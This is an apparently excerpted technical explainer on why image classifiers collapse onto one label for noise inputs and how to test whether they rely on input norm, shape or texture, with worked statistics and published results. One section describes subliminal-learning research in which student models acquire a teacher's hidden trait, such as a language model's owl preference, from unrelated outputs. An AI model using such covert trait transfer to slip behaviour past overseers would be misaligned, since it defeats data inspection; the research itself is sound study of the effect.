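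In a network with no convolutions, whether predictions on noise collapse onto one class depends on the weights. For noise with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a first-layer neuron computes μΣwᵢ + σΣwᵢzᵢ plus its bias, where the zᵢ are independent standard normal values. The first term is the same for every noise image, and the second varies between images with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂. With MNIST's mean and standard deviation, a neuron whose 784 weights all equal 0.05 receives a constant 5.1 and a random part with a standard deviation of about 0.4. If half the weights are −0.05 instead, the constant part is zero and the standard deviation is unchanged. A network of mostly mixed-sign neurons may therefore respond quite differently to two noise images.

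### Shrinking features and the best constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's output on unfamiliar inputs approaches what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, this constant is the list of class frequencies in the training set. Suppose 60% of the training images are cats and 40% are dogs, and a network gives every image the same probability p of being a cat. Its average loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). The loss is 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.984 at p = 0.9. Its minimum is 0.673, at p = 0.6.

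In the proposed mechanism, training leaves each layer's weights sensitive to only a few directions, the ones that the features of training images occupy. An unfamiliar image produces features that lie partly outside those directions, so the next layer's weighted sums are smaller than usual. If each of five layers passed on 70% of the normal magnitude, only 17% would remain. The biases do not shrink, so they come to determine the output. According to Kang and colleagues, the biases alone produce an output close to the optimal constant solution, because training has tuned them to the labels.

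Experiments testing this idea measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a second classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The easier this was, the closer the main network's outputs were to the optimal constant solution. The trend held across eight datasets of images and text, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers.

As the researchers rotated MNIST digits or added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, the weighted sums in the networks' later layers shrank, and a smaller share of each feature vector lay in the directions to which the weights were sensitive. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. They saw similar trends in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and in small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

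Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 cannot distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that logits shrink towards zero. The classes in each dataset are equally or nearly equally common, so the optimal constant solution is roughly 10% for each class, and any network whose logits shrink towards zero would produce the same output. Kang and colleagues address this with networks that predict a mean and a variance instead of a class. The predicted variance grew as the inputs became less familiar, which a general shrinking of outputs would not produce.

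Kang and colleagues prove their theorem for a simpler case, with two classes, an exponential loss, inputs with a norm of at most 1, and ReLU networks without biases, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The network must also be deeper and wider than one that already fits the training data. Under these assumptions, each layer has a single direction that matters, and if an input's features have almost no component along that direction in even one layer, the final output is small. They hypothesize that the features of unfamiliar inputs have almost no component along this direction, which is consistent with their measurements but not proved by the theorem.

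A separate result concerns a network with one bias, added to the last layer. This bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples that the network classifies by the narrowest margin. It matches the optimal constant solution only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. If 30 of them are positive and 20 are negative, the bias is positive, and predictions for inputs whose features vanish collapse onto the positive class even if the training set is balanced.

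Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In the first, adversarial digits produced larger features than ordinary digits, and outputs further from the constant. In the second, a network that estimated ages from photographs followed the predicted trend when the photographs were blurred, but not when they contained impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. As the noise increased, the features grew and the estimated ages rose. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

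### Noise that resembles a texture

The wrinkle example suggests another explanation, that networks give noise the label of a real class whose surface looks like noise. Menn and colleagues noticed that chain mail, prayer rugs, doormats and window screens all contain grids and squares. They guess that a network defaults to classes with such simple shapes unless the image supplies further information. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks treat added noise as part of an object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object.

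A channel's average response over all positions is a texture statistic because it measures how often a local pattern occurs, but not where. All noise images have nearly the same averages, so the last layer assigns them to the class whose weights fit those averages best.

All four ImageNet networks chose a textured class, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because most ImageNet classes are animals and ordinary objects. But Menn and colleagues identified this common feature after seeing the results. For CIFAR-10, they suggest that cats and birds appear in so many shapes and postures that the network uses these classes for anything it cannot distinguish. For MNIST, Borji and Lin's explanation is that an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits. None of the three studies tested its explanation on a new dataset.

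### Confidence behind the same label

Collapse can occur with almost any level of confidence. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose a network with ten classes always gives "cat" a logit of 0.05 and the other nine classes a logit of 0. The probability of "cat" is then 10.5%, against 9.9% for each of the others, and the network labels every image "cat". If the "cat" logit is always 5 instead, the probability of "cat" is 94.3%. The response entropy is zero in both cases, even though the first network's probabilities are nearly equal.

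A tester should therefore report the average probability of the top class alongside the response entropy. The table gives these averages as percentages. The Gaussian column comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). The smoothed column comes from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), in which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf blurred a mixture of pixel-shuffled images and uniform noise, then restored the contrast.

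| Training set | Gaussian noise | Smoothed noise | Equal probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 91 | 46.3 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77 | 82.5 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77 | 61.4 | 1 |

The two columns differ in both network and noise, so the gap between 91% and 46.3% on MNIST does not isolate the effect of smoothing. *Cautious Deep Learning* reports much lower confidence for Inception-v4, which gave 100 noise images an average probability of 8.4% for its top class, "kite".

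*Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) tested an MNIST network on random pixels and on shuffled digits, and the network labeled some of these images as digits with over 90% confidence. High confidence on a scrambled image therefore doesn't show that the network detected a digit in it.

A network's response to noise can also change while its accuracy stays the same. Hein and colleagues made noise images half of each training batch for a CIFAR-10 network, and trained it to assign equal probability to every class on those images. Its average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, but its test error on photographs remained 8.87%.

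### Testing the explanations against each other

The three explanations make different predictions about a network's features and confidence.

| Explanation | Features on noise | Confidence | Favourite class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging over positions | Nearly the same for every image | Any level | Not determined |
| Reversion to the optimal constant | Small in the later layers | Close to the training frequencies | The most common class, or a near tie |
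| Resemblance to a texture | Similar to those of a real class | Often high | A class with a noise-like surface |

Geirhos and colleagues found that the categories the networks predicted most often did not match the category frequencies in ImageNet, and concluded that the responses were not approaching the training distribution. This is weaker evidence against Kang and colleagues than it seems, because their hypothesis is about predicted probabilities rather than labels. A network that output the exact training frequencies for every noise image would always predict the most common class, so its labels wouldn't match the frequencies either. If many classes are almost equally common, small deviations from those frequencies could determine which class is predicted, and the deviations could differ between networks.

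The confidence figures are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A CIFAR-100 network that had reverted to the training frequencies would give each class 1%, but Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an average of 77% for the top class on Gaussian noise. The same network averaged 56% on photographs of unfamiliar scenes and 66% on the test images it got wrong. It was more confident about noise than about either set of photographs, although noise is further from its training images. Inception-v4's 8.4% is closer to the prediction, but still 84 times the 0.1% that equal probabilities would give.

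Dai tested whether biases caused the collapse onto "bird". If noise activated no filters, each logit would be close to its class's bias in the last layer, and the network would predict the class with the largest bias. "Bird" did not have the largest bias, and the weighted sums on noise were not small. This rules out the simplest bias explanation for that network, but not Kang and colleagues' version, because biases in earlier layers affect the last layer's input and so contribute to those weighted sums.

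A more complete check is to replace the features at a late layer with zeros and record the resulting label, as Kang and colleagues did with the output probabilities. If noise gets the same label and its features are much smaller than those of real images, the biases are the likely cause. If its features are as large as usual and close to those of real doormats, texture is the more likely cause.

Retraining a CIFAR-10 network with twice as many trucks as any other class would further separate the two explanations. The optimal constant solution would then be 18% (2/11) for "truck" and 9% for each other class, so a network that reverts to it should label noise "truck" with low confidence. If the collapse comes from texture, the network should usually still label noise "cat" or "bird".

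### What happens when the input is scaled up

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network assigns almost all its probability to one class when its input is scaled up far enough. Such a network divides input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function plus a constant, Vx + a. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α eventually moves it into a region it never leaves. From then on the logits are αVx + a, so the gap between any two classes' logits grows linearly with α.

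For example, let the logits be 2α + 5 for "cat" and 3α for "bird". At α = 1 they are 7 and 3, and the network predicts "cat" with 98% confidence. The logits are equal at α = 5. At α = 10 they are 25 and 30, and the network predicts "bird" with 99.3% confidence. This confidence approaches 100% as α increases. The bias of 5 decides the label for faint inputs, as in the darkening experiments of Geng and colleagues, but does not affect the label for very large ones.

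The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no two classes have identical rows in V, which is almost always true of a trained network. It does not imply that predictions collapse onto one class, because different directions can lead to different classes. It also does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values cannot grow without limit.

The required factors can still be small. Hein and colleagues scaled up uniform noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. When they clipped the enlarged noise back to the valid range, the network was still over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the noise images for every dataset. But clipping changes the noise considerably. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the pixels exceed the maximum and become white.

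*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that converging to a constant and diverging are both correct descriptions, each in its own regime, partly because softmax outputs cannot diverge. But diverging logits push a classifier's softmax towards certainty, so this does not settle which result applies to noise. The kind of change to the input matters more. Kang and colleagues mostly studied inputs with unfamiliar content, and their theorem limits the norm, whereas Hein and colleagues kept the direction fixed and let the norm grow. Noise matched to the norm of real images avoids the extreme Hein and colleagues describe.

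If a network takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and a preprocessing error leaves the noise on a scale from 0 to 255, the input is 255 times too large. The network may then label every image with nearly 100% confidence, even if its confidence would have been low on correctly scaled noise. Checking the norm of the final inputs will reveal the error.

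## Reaching a verdict from the results

A single altered input rarely shows which property a classifier uses, because classifiers that use different properties can give it the same label. The table lists the labels to expect on five kinds of input from four hypothetical classifiers, each of which uses only one property: shape, texture, the histogram of pixel values, or the input norm. These labels are for frozen models whose preprocessing does not give all images the same norm.

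| Property used | Original images | Rescaled brightness | Fresh pixel shuffle | Gaussian noise, one norm | Gaussian noise, each image's norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | Mostly correct | Same labels over a wide range | Unrelated to the original labels, often one class | Usually one class | Usually one class |
| Texture | Correct where surfaces differ | Same labels over a wide range | Unrelated to the original labels, often one class | Usually one class | Usually one class |
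| Histogram | Above chance | Labels change | Same labels as the originals | One class | Labels may change with the norm |
| Norm | No better than the norm-only baseline | Labels change at fixed norms | Same labels as the originals | One class | Same labels as the originals |

Real classifiers combine cues, so their results usually fall between the rows. The rows for shape and texture have the same entries for every altered input, so these tests cannot distinguish the two.

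### Noise at one norm and at many

All four classifiers tend to give one label to noise at a single norm. Suppose a norm reader labels images "1" below a norm of 8, "7" from 8 to 10 and "0" above 10. If every noise image has a norm of 9.4, the norm reader labels all of them "7". Its response entropy is then zero, the same as for a shape-based network that collapses for one of the reasons in the previous section, so the collapse doesn't prove that a network ignores the norm.

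Suppose that 99% of networks that use input magnitude would collapse on this noise, and so would 95% of networks that use shape. Observing a collapse then multiplies the odds in favour of magnitude over shape by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which is almost no evidence.

Which label the network gives the noise is slightly more informative. A network that classifies by norm should give the noise the label it usually gives to real images of the same norm, which is "7" in this example. If it labels all the noise "0" instead, that is evidence against its using the norm, even though the noise has only one norm.

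The test is much stronger if each noise image has the norm of a different real image. The norms then cover their natural range, so the norm reader should produce all three labels, in the same proportions as on the originals. If the network still labels everything "7", it is not applying a norm rule to these inputs. If its labels change from "1" to "7" to "0" as the norm rises, that supports norm reading, because the noise contains no digit that could explain the order.

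A collapse at varied norms is evidence only against the network using the measure of magnitude that the tester varied. A network that uses total ink could still collapse on zero-mean noise, as explained earlier, and one that counts edges could collapse on any of this noise because it has many edges at every norm.

Neither result establishes that the network recognises shapes. If its labels don't follow the norm, the network may be using texture or the usual location of the ink. Labels that follow the norm on noise don't rule out shape recognition, because noise contains no shapes and the network may still use shape on intact digits.

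### Statistics to report

The network and the norm-only baseline should be tested on the same images. Let b be the number of images that only the network labels correctly, and c the number that only the baseline labels correctly. The network's lead is b − c images, with a standard error of about √(b + c) if the two are equally accurate. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the comparison.

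For the shuffled images, the basic measure is the agreement A, the share of images that keep their label after shuffling. Some labels will match by chance. If p_c is the share of original images with predicted label c, and q_c is the share of shuffled images with that label, then the chance agreement is

E = Σ_c p_c q_c.

Cohen's kappa, κ = (A − E)/(1 − E), rescales the result so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means that every label stays the same.

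Chance agreement matters most when a network gives most images the same label. Suppose it labels 60% of the originals "8" and all the shuffled images "8". A and E are both 60%, so κ is 0 and the agreement isn't evidence that the network ignores pixel order. If the network labels all the originals "8" as well, A and E are both 100% and κ is undefined, so the test can't show what the network's predictions depend on.

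Mutual information measures how closely the predicted class follows the norm. The tester sorts the norms into bands s and computes

I = Σ_{s,c} p(s, c) log₂ [p(s, c) / (p(s) p(c))],

where p(s, c) is the share of inputs that lie in band s and receive label c. The result is in bits. It is zero if every band has the same mix of labels, and it can never exceed the response entropy. Dividing it by the response entropy gives the fraction of the variation in labels that the norm accounts for.

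The association between predicted labels and input norm should be measured on the noise rather than the original images. Zeros have more ink than ones, so on real digits even a perfect shape-based classifier's labels are associated with the norm. Noise contains no digit shapes that could create this association.

Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information. For B bands, K classes and n inputs, the average excess is about (B − 1)(K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits when the labels are unrelated to the norm. With ten bands, ten classes and 1,000 inputs, the excess is about 0.06 bits. A tester can check this figure by randomly pairing the labels with the norms many times and recomputing I each time.

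Mutual information also doesn't show which labels go with which noise levels. A network that labels light noise "0" and heavy noise "1" could score as high as one that does the opposite, although only the second matches how real digits vary. The tester should therefore also look at the table of labels by band.

The last two measures are response entropy and average confidence. If a network classifies by input norm, its confidence should fall near the norms where its label changes, because its two highest logits are almost equal there. The tester should also train several networks from different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training images, and report each network's results separately.

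### What accuracy means after a collapse

If a network gives every test image the same label, its accuracy is the share of test images that have that label. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, of which 1,135 are ones and 892 are fives. A network that always predicts "1" scores 11.35%, and one that always predicts "5" scores 8.92%.

The first of these networks uses nothing in the image, yet a careless significance test would show that it is better than guessing. With 10,000 images and a true accuracy of 10%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so 11.35% is 4.5 standard errors above 10%. If accuracy drops from 11.35% on one kind of altered digit to 8.92% on another, the network may only have switched from predicting one label for every image to predicting a different one.

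A collapsed network has 100% accuracy on one class and 0% on the other nine, so averaging its per-class accuracies, as one would for an unbalanced test set, always gives exactly 10%.

Nielsen's slow-learning network, described earlier, may be a real example. After its first pass through the training data, it scored 11.39%, classifying only four more images correctly than a network that always predicts "1".

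### One invented data set from start to finish

In an invented example, a test set contains 100 ones, 100 sevens and 100 zeros. Of these images, 105 have a low input norm, 100 a medium norm and 95 a high norm. The best rule that uses only the norm labels 190 of the 300 correctly, or 63.3%.

The network under test labels 186 images correctly, or 62%. It is right on 40 images that the norm rule gets wrong, and wrong on 44 that the norm rule gets right. The difference is 4 images with a standard error of √84 ≈ 9, so the network's accuracy is indistinguishable from the norm rule's, and input magnitude could account for all of it.

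The network labels 110 of the original images "1", 90 "7" and 100 "0". Multiplying every pixel by 0.7 changes these counts to 195, 80 and 25. The predictions shift towards digits with lower total pixel values, as expected if the network uses input magnitude.

Next, the tester shuffles each image with a fresh permutation.

| Label on the original | "1" after shuffling | "7" after shuffling | "0" after shuffling |
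| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "1" | 72 | 26 | 12 |
| "7" | 12 | 42 | 36 |
| "0" | 2 | 8 | 90 |

The network keeps its label for 72 + 42 + 90 = 204 images, so A is 68%. The column totals are 86, 76 and 138, which gives a chance agreement of

E = (110 × 86 + 90 × 76 + 100 × 138)/300² = 33.4%,

and κ = (0.680 − 0.334)/(1 − 0.334) ≈ 0.52.

A network that classified exactly by input norm would have κ = 1, so this network does not. Of the 96 labels that changed, 74 moved towards a heavier digit and 22 towards a lighter one. This may be because the network estimates ink partly from edges, and shuffling adds edges. The labels could also have changed because the network uses some shape along with magnitude, but the loss of shape doesn't explain why most changes go in one direction.

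The tester then makes 300 Gaussian images with a norm of 9.4, in the middle of the medium band. The network labels all of them "7", so the response entropy is zero. A network that classifies by norm would give this label, but a network that gives all noise the same label regardless of norm would have a one-in-three chance of giving it too, if that label were random. The result therefore adds little evidence that the network uses the norm.

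Finally, the tester makes one noise image for each original, matching its mean and variance and therefore its norm.

| Norm band | Predicted "1" | Predicted "7" | Predicted "0" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 90 | 15 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 75 | 15 |
| Heavy | 0 | 15 | 80 |

The response entropy is 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three classes. The mutual information between norm band and label is 0.83 bits, so the norm band accounts for 52% of the variation in labels. The finite sample is expected to inflate the mutual information by only about 0.01 bits. The labels also follow the expected order across the norm bands. The network's average confidence is 47% within 0.3 of the norms where its label changes and 66% elsewhere, which is consistent with a rule that assigns labels by norm thresholds.

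The tester repeats everything with four more seeds.

| Seed | Accuracy (%) | Mutual information on varied-norm noise (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 58 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 65 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 61 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.88 |

None of the five results is evidence of shape recognition. For four of the networks, the tester can conclude that magnitude could explain the accuracy and that the labels follow magnitude even when no digit is present. The network from seed 3 also has accuracy near the baseline, but its labels barely follow the norm, so it may use another weak cue, such as the amount of ink in the top half of the image. Reporting only the average mutual information, 0.65 bits, would have hidden this difference.

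Zero-mean noise with the same norms would show whether the four networks that follow magnitude use the norm or total ink.

### Students that learn digits from noise

These tests would be useful in research on subliminal learning. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that a student can acquire a trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it. For instance, a language model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls. The same effect appeared in a small digit classifier.

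The digit experiment has four steps:

1. A network has ten class logits and a few auxiliary logits, extra outputs with no assigned meaning.
2. The teacher trains on labelled MNIST digits using only its class logits. Its auxiliary outputs change anyway, because both sets of logits depend on the same hidden layers.
3. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains on noise images to reproduce the teacher's auxiliary logits.
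4. The experimenter tests the student's class logits on real digits.

The student's training includes no digits, labels or class logits, yet it learns to classify digits. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student start with the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the inputs are.

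Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 seeds. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and three auxiliary logits, and the students trained for five passes over 60,000 images of uniform noise. The students' accuracy on test digits averaged 55.28%, with a standard deviation of 10.48 points and a range of 26.31% to 76.04%.

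In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) varied the number of auxiliary outputs and the number of noise images, averaging results over 20 seeds. With only 1,000 noise images per training pass, adding auxiliary outputs raised accuracy until it levelled off at about 29%. With a single auxiliary output, accuracy peaked at about 83% as the number of noise images increased, then declined. The best students had 500 auxiliary outputs and a million noise images per pass. These students and their teacher started with different random weights in their hidden layers but the same weights in their output layers.

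| Classifier | Accuracy on MNIST (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Nielsen's darkness rule | 22.25 |
| Student, 1,000 noise images per pass, many auxiliary outputs | about 29 |
| Student, 60,000 noise images per pass, three auxiliary outputs | 55.28 |
| Student, one auxiliary output, best number of noise images | about 83 |
| Student, 500 auxiliary outputs, a million noise images per pass | 96.82 |
| Teacher of the 500-output student | 96.86 |

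The 29% plateau is close enough to the darkness rule's accuracy that input magnitude could plausibly explain it. A rule with narrow bands, or one that uses both the norm and total ink, could be more accurate than Nielsen's and might close part of the seven-point gap. Until someone computes that baseline for the same preprocessed images, we can't conclude from the 29% plateau that these students learned anything about where the ink lies.

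The students that scored 83% did far better than magnitude alone would probably allow, but they may not use contours. Like the networks that Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained on corrupted digits, they may rely largely on where the ink usually lies in each digit.

In the informal forum post *zroe1's shortform*, zroe1 speculates about what the students learn. In an MNIST student's last hidden layer, about as many directions stood out from the initial weights as there were auxiliary logits. If a weak student acquires only a few directions from its teacher, one of them could reflect the overall amount of ink, but nobody has shown that it does.

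### What the existing experiments rule out

Kitkana and Arora isolated the cause of the students' accuracy with one intervention. At each training step, they compared the update that improves the student's match to the teacher on noise with the update that would improve digit classification. The two updates were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps. On those steps, Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from the student's update. The student still matched the teacher's noise outputs as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, with a standard deviation of 1.33 points across seeds.

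The students' digit accuracy therefore depends on this small shared part of the updates. But any update that helps classify digits would count as shared, including one that made the student more sensitive to ink, so the intervention does not identify which cue the students use.

At least some of the altered students must have used more than one label, even though their 10.14% average might suggest that each had collapsed onto a single class. Collapsed networks can score only between 8.92% and 11.35% on this test set, and scores confined to that range cannot have a standard deviation much above 1.22, which is less than the spread across seeds.

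Brockers and colleagues describe another way a low score can mislead. When they gave the student a new random class head (the layer that produces the class logits), average accuracy stayed at chance, but they point out that a single student of this kind can often exceed 20%. In their idealised case, the student separates all ten digits perfectly and the random class head assigns the ten labels in a random order. About 26% of the time, at least two labels will be right, giving an accuracy of at least 20%.

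Such a student would separate all ten digits but give eight of them the wrong label. Its accuracy is below the darkness baseline, so comparing accuracies would wrongly suggest that it uses magnitude. Its confusion matrix would have one large entry in every row, mostly in the wrong column, and the mutual information between true and predicted class would be the full 3.32 bits. A tester should check for this pattern before attributing any weak score to magnitude, especially if part of the network was never trained.

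### Shuffled and norm-matched controls for students

A search of published work up to October 2026 found no test of these students on shuffled digits or norm-matched noise. The closest experiment is in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which shuffled the images used to train the student. The student reached 75.16% on MNIST when it shared the teacher's initial weights and 9.52% when it did not. Random noise worked best as training input, followed by real digits, while shuffled pixels did worse still or failed. These results show which training inputs transfer the teacher's ability, but not what the student uses when it later classifies an intact digit.

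Anyone running the missing controls will need to account for the students' unusual training data. Brockers and colleagues normalised the digits but not the noise, whose pixels were uniform random values between −1 and 1. The expected square of such a pixel is 1/3, so the norm of a noise image is about √(784/3) ≈ 16.2, and its standard deviation across images is only 0.26. After normalisation, an image of a 1 with 50 fully inked pixels has a norm of about 23, and an image of a 0 with 150 has a norm of about 36. The students therefore trained on images with nearly the same norm, which is below the range of typical digits.

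Testing the student on more of its training noise would repeat the mistake of using only one norm. The tester should generate noise with the same range of norms as the normalised digits, from the low twenties to the high thirties, and measure how much the predicted class depends on the norm. The results would support a norm rule if the predictions moved from digits with little ink to digits with more as the norm increased, and would count against it if they collapsed to one class.

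The shuffled test should move only the active pixels, as it should for ordinary networks. Training on noise does not remove the problem of untrained border weights. A student that shares its teacher's initial weights starts with the same border weights, and training it to match the teacher should change them little.

Independent random pixels do not reliably activate convolutional features, so Brockers and colleagues trained their convolutional students on Perlin noise, which varies smoothly across the image. If a convolutional student collapses on Gaussian noise, the tester should repeat the test with Perlin noise scaled to the same range of norms. Perlin noise has spatial structure, however, so it controls for digit shapes but not for every kind of pattern.

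The tests should be run on each student separately, because the 29% plateau is an average over 20 seeds. If those students vary as much as the ones Kitkana and Arora trained, some score below the darkness rule and others near 40%. Magnitude might explain all of the lower-scoring students' accuracy but only part of the higher-scoring students' accuracy.

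## Separating shape from texture with patch shuffling and related tests

A full pixel shuffle destroys both shape and texture, so separating the two requires images that lose one and keep the other. The usual method is patch shuffling, which cuts each image into a k × k grid of square blocks and rearranges the blocks at random without rearranging the pixels inside them.

### Block size

Block size determines how much shape survives. In a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, a 2 × 2 grid gives blocks 112 pixels wide, large enough to hold an animal's head. An 8 × 8 grid gives blocks 28 pixels wide, which may hold an eye or a patch of fur.

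The third column of the table gives the share of horizontal 20-pixel lines that cross a block border, and the fourth gives the share of side-by-side pixel pairs that a border separates. The last row, with single-pixel blocks, is a full pixel shuffle.

| Grid | Block width (pixels) | 20-pixel lines cut (%) | Neighbouring pixels separated (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 2 | 112 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 3 × 3 | about 75 | 19 | 0.9 |
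| 6 × 6 | about 37 | 46 | 2.2 |
| 8 × 8 | 28 | 65 | 3.1 |
| 14 × 14 | 16 | 100 | 5.8 |
| 224 × 224 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

A 14 × 14 grid breaks every one of these lines but leaves 94% of neighbouring pixels together, so fine texture largely survives it.

Patch shuffling preserves the pixel histogram, total ink and input norm at every block size, so a classifier that relies on the norm should keep the same labels on every grid. A classifier that relies on global shape should start to fail on coarse grids, and one that relies on local shape should fail once the blocks are smaller than the parts it uses. One that relies on texture should keep working until the blocks shrink to about the size of the repeating pattern. Because the expected effects depend on block size, testing several grids is much more informative than testing one.

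Randomly rearranging the blocks of a picture leaves one block in its original place on average, however many blocks there are. On a 2 × 2 grid, that block is a quarter of the picture. One in 24 random 2 × 2 shuffles leaves the whole picture unchanged, so the tester should redraw those shuffles.

Fully connected networks need more care, since they can fail merely because familiar pieces have moved. On MNIST, patch shuffling also moves ink onto border pixels whose weights are untrained. Cropping the digits to the active region before shuffling and padding them again afterwards avoids this second problem.

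### False edges at the borders

Patch shuffling, like the scrambling used in vision research, adds edges that the original pictures lacked. These edges form a grid of straight lines where unrelated patches meet, and they alone might make a classifier fail.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, built a control for this. They shuffled an image, copied the two-pixel-wide strips along its block borders, and pasted those strips onto the unshuffled original. The result has the grid lines but keeps every block in place. The table shows how much accuracy three networks kept, apparently as a percentage of their accuracy on the originals. "Basic" training used only random crops and flips, and "modern" training used a longer schedule with many more kinds of image alteration.

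| Network | Grid | Grid lines only | Full patch shuffle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, basic training | 4 × 4 | 80.9 | 54.8 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 8 × 8 | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 4 × 4 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 8 × 8 | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 4 × 4 | 95.7 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 8 × 8 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

The models always lost more points to shuffling than to the lines alone, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that border artefacts don't explain the whole effect. But the artefacts may explain a lot of it for some models. On the 8 × 8 grid, the modern ResNet50 lost 66 points to shuffling and 45 to the lines alone, while ConvNeXt V2 lost 65 points to shuffling and only 9 to the lines.

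The control probably overstates the damage, though. On an 8 × 8 grid, the strips replace about 12% of the picture and interrupt real contours. Each strip also creates up to three jumps in brightness, one down its middle and one on each side, where the shuffled picture has only one. Since the lines affect some networks much more than others, a tester should run the overlay on the network under test.

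### Cue-conflict images

Patch shuffling removes shape and measures how much accuracy is left. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, instead put shape and texture in conflict. They first tried silhouettes and edge drawings, and networks did much worse than people. This result was hard to interpret because networks also tend to fail on any image that looks unlike their training data. The researchers therefore made natural-looking images in which shape and texture indicated different classes.

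They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures. All of the source pictures were ones that the four networks under test had classified correctly. The 1,280 results included the cat in elephant skin described earlier. People and networks assigned each one to one of 16 categories, and the instructions to people did not favour shape or texture. The shape bias is

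shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

which leaves out answers that match neither cue.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which style transfer gave each photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer indicated the class, and the network's shape bias rose to 81%. The architecture therefore does not force the network to prefer texture.

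### Networks that see only small patches

A texture bias would make sense if texture were enough to classify ImageNet images. Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested whether it is in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Their BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 in which no unit has a receptive field wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels, so they can't learn how distant parts of an object relate to each other.

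Geirhos and colleagues report the following top-5 accuracies, the share of images for which the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Random guessing would score 0.5%. Each network was tested on the kind of image it was trained on.

| Network | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3 | 29.3 |
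| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |

A network limited to patches 33 pixels wide reaches most of a full ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs, but is much less accurate when the textures have been repainted. So a network can do well on ImageNet without global shape. These results don't show that the full ResNet-50 works this way, and they don't isolate texture, because a patch that size can contain a beak or the rim of a wheel.

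### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to the cue-conflict images on three grounds. The texture source also carries colour and pieces of contour, so an "elephant" answer may not come from texture alone. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture covers far more of the picture than the shape does. Human participants answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

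Their alternative is to remove one cue, leave the others, and measure accuracy. They used a 3 × 3 patch shuffle to remove global shape, a 6 × 6 shuffle to remove local shape, and greyscale conversion to remove colour. They used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, to remove texture. Twenty people and twelve networks sorted 800 photographs into 16 categories, and this time people chose from written labels. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

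| Viewer | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
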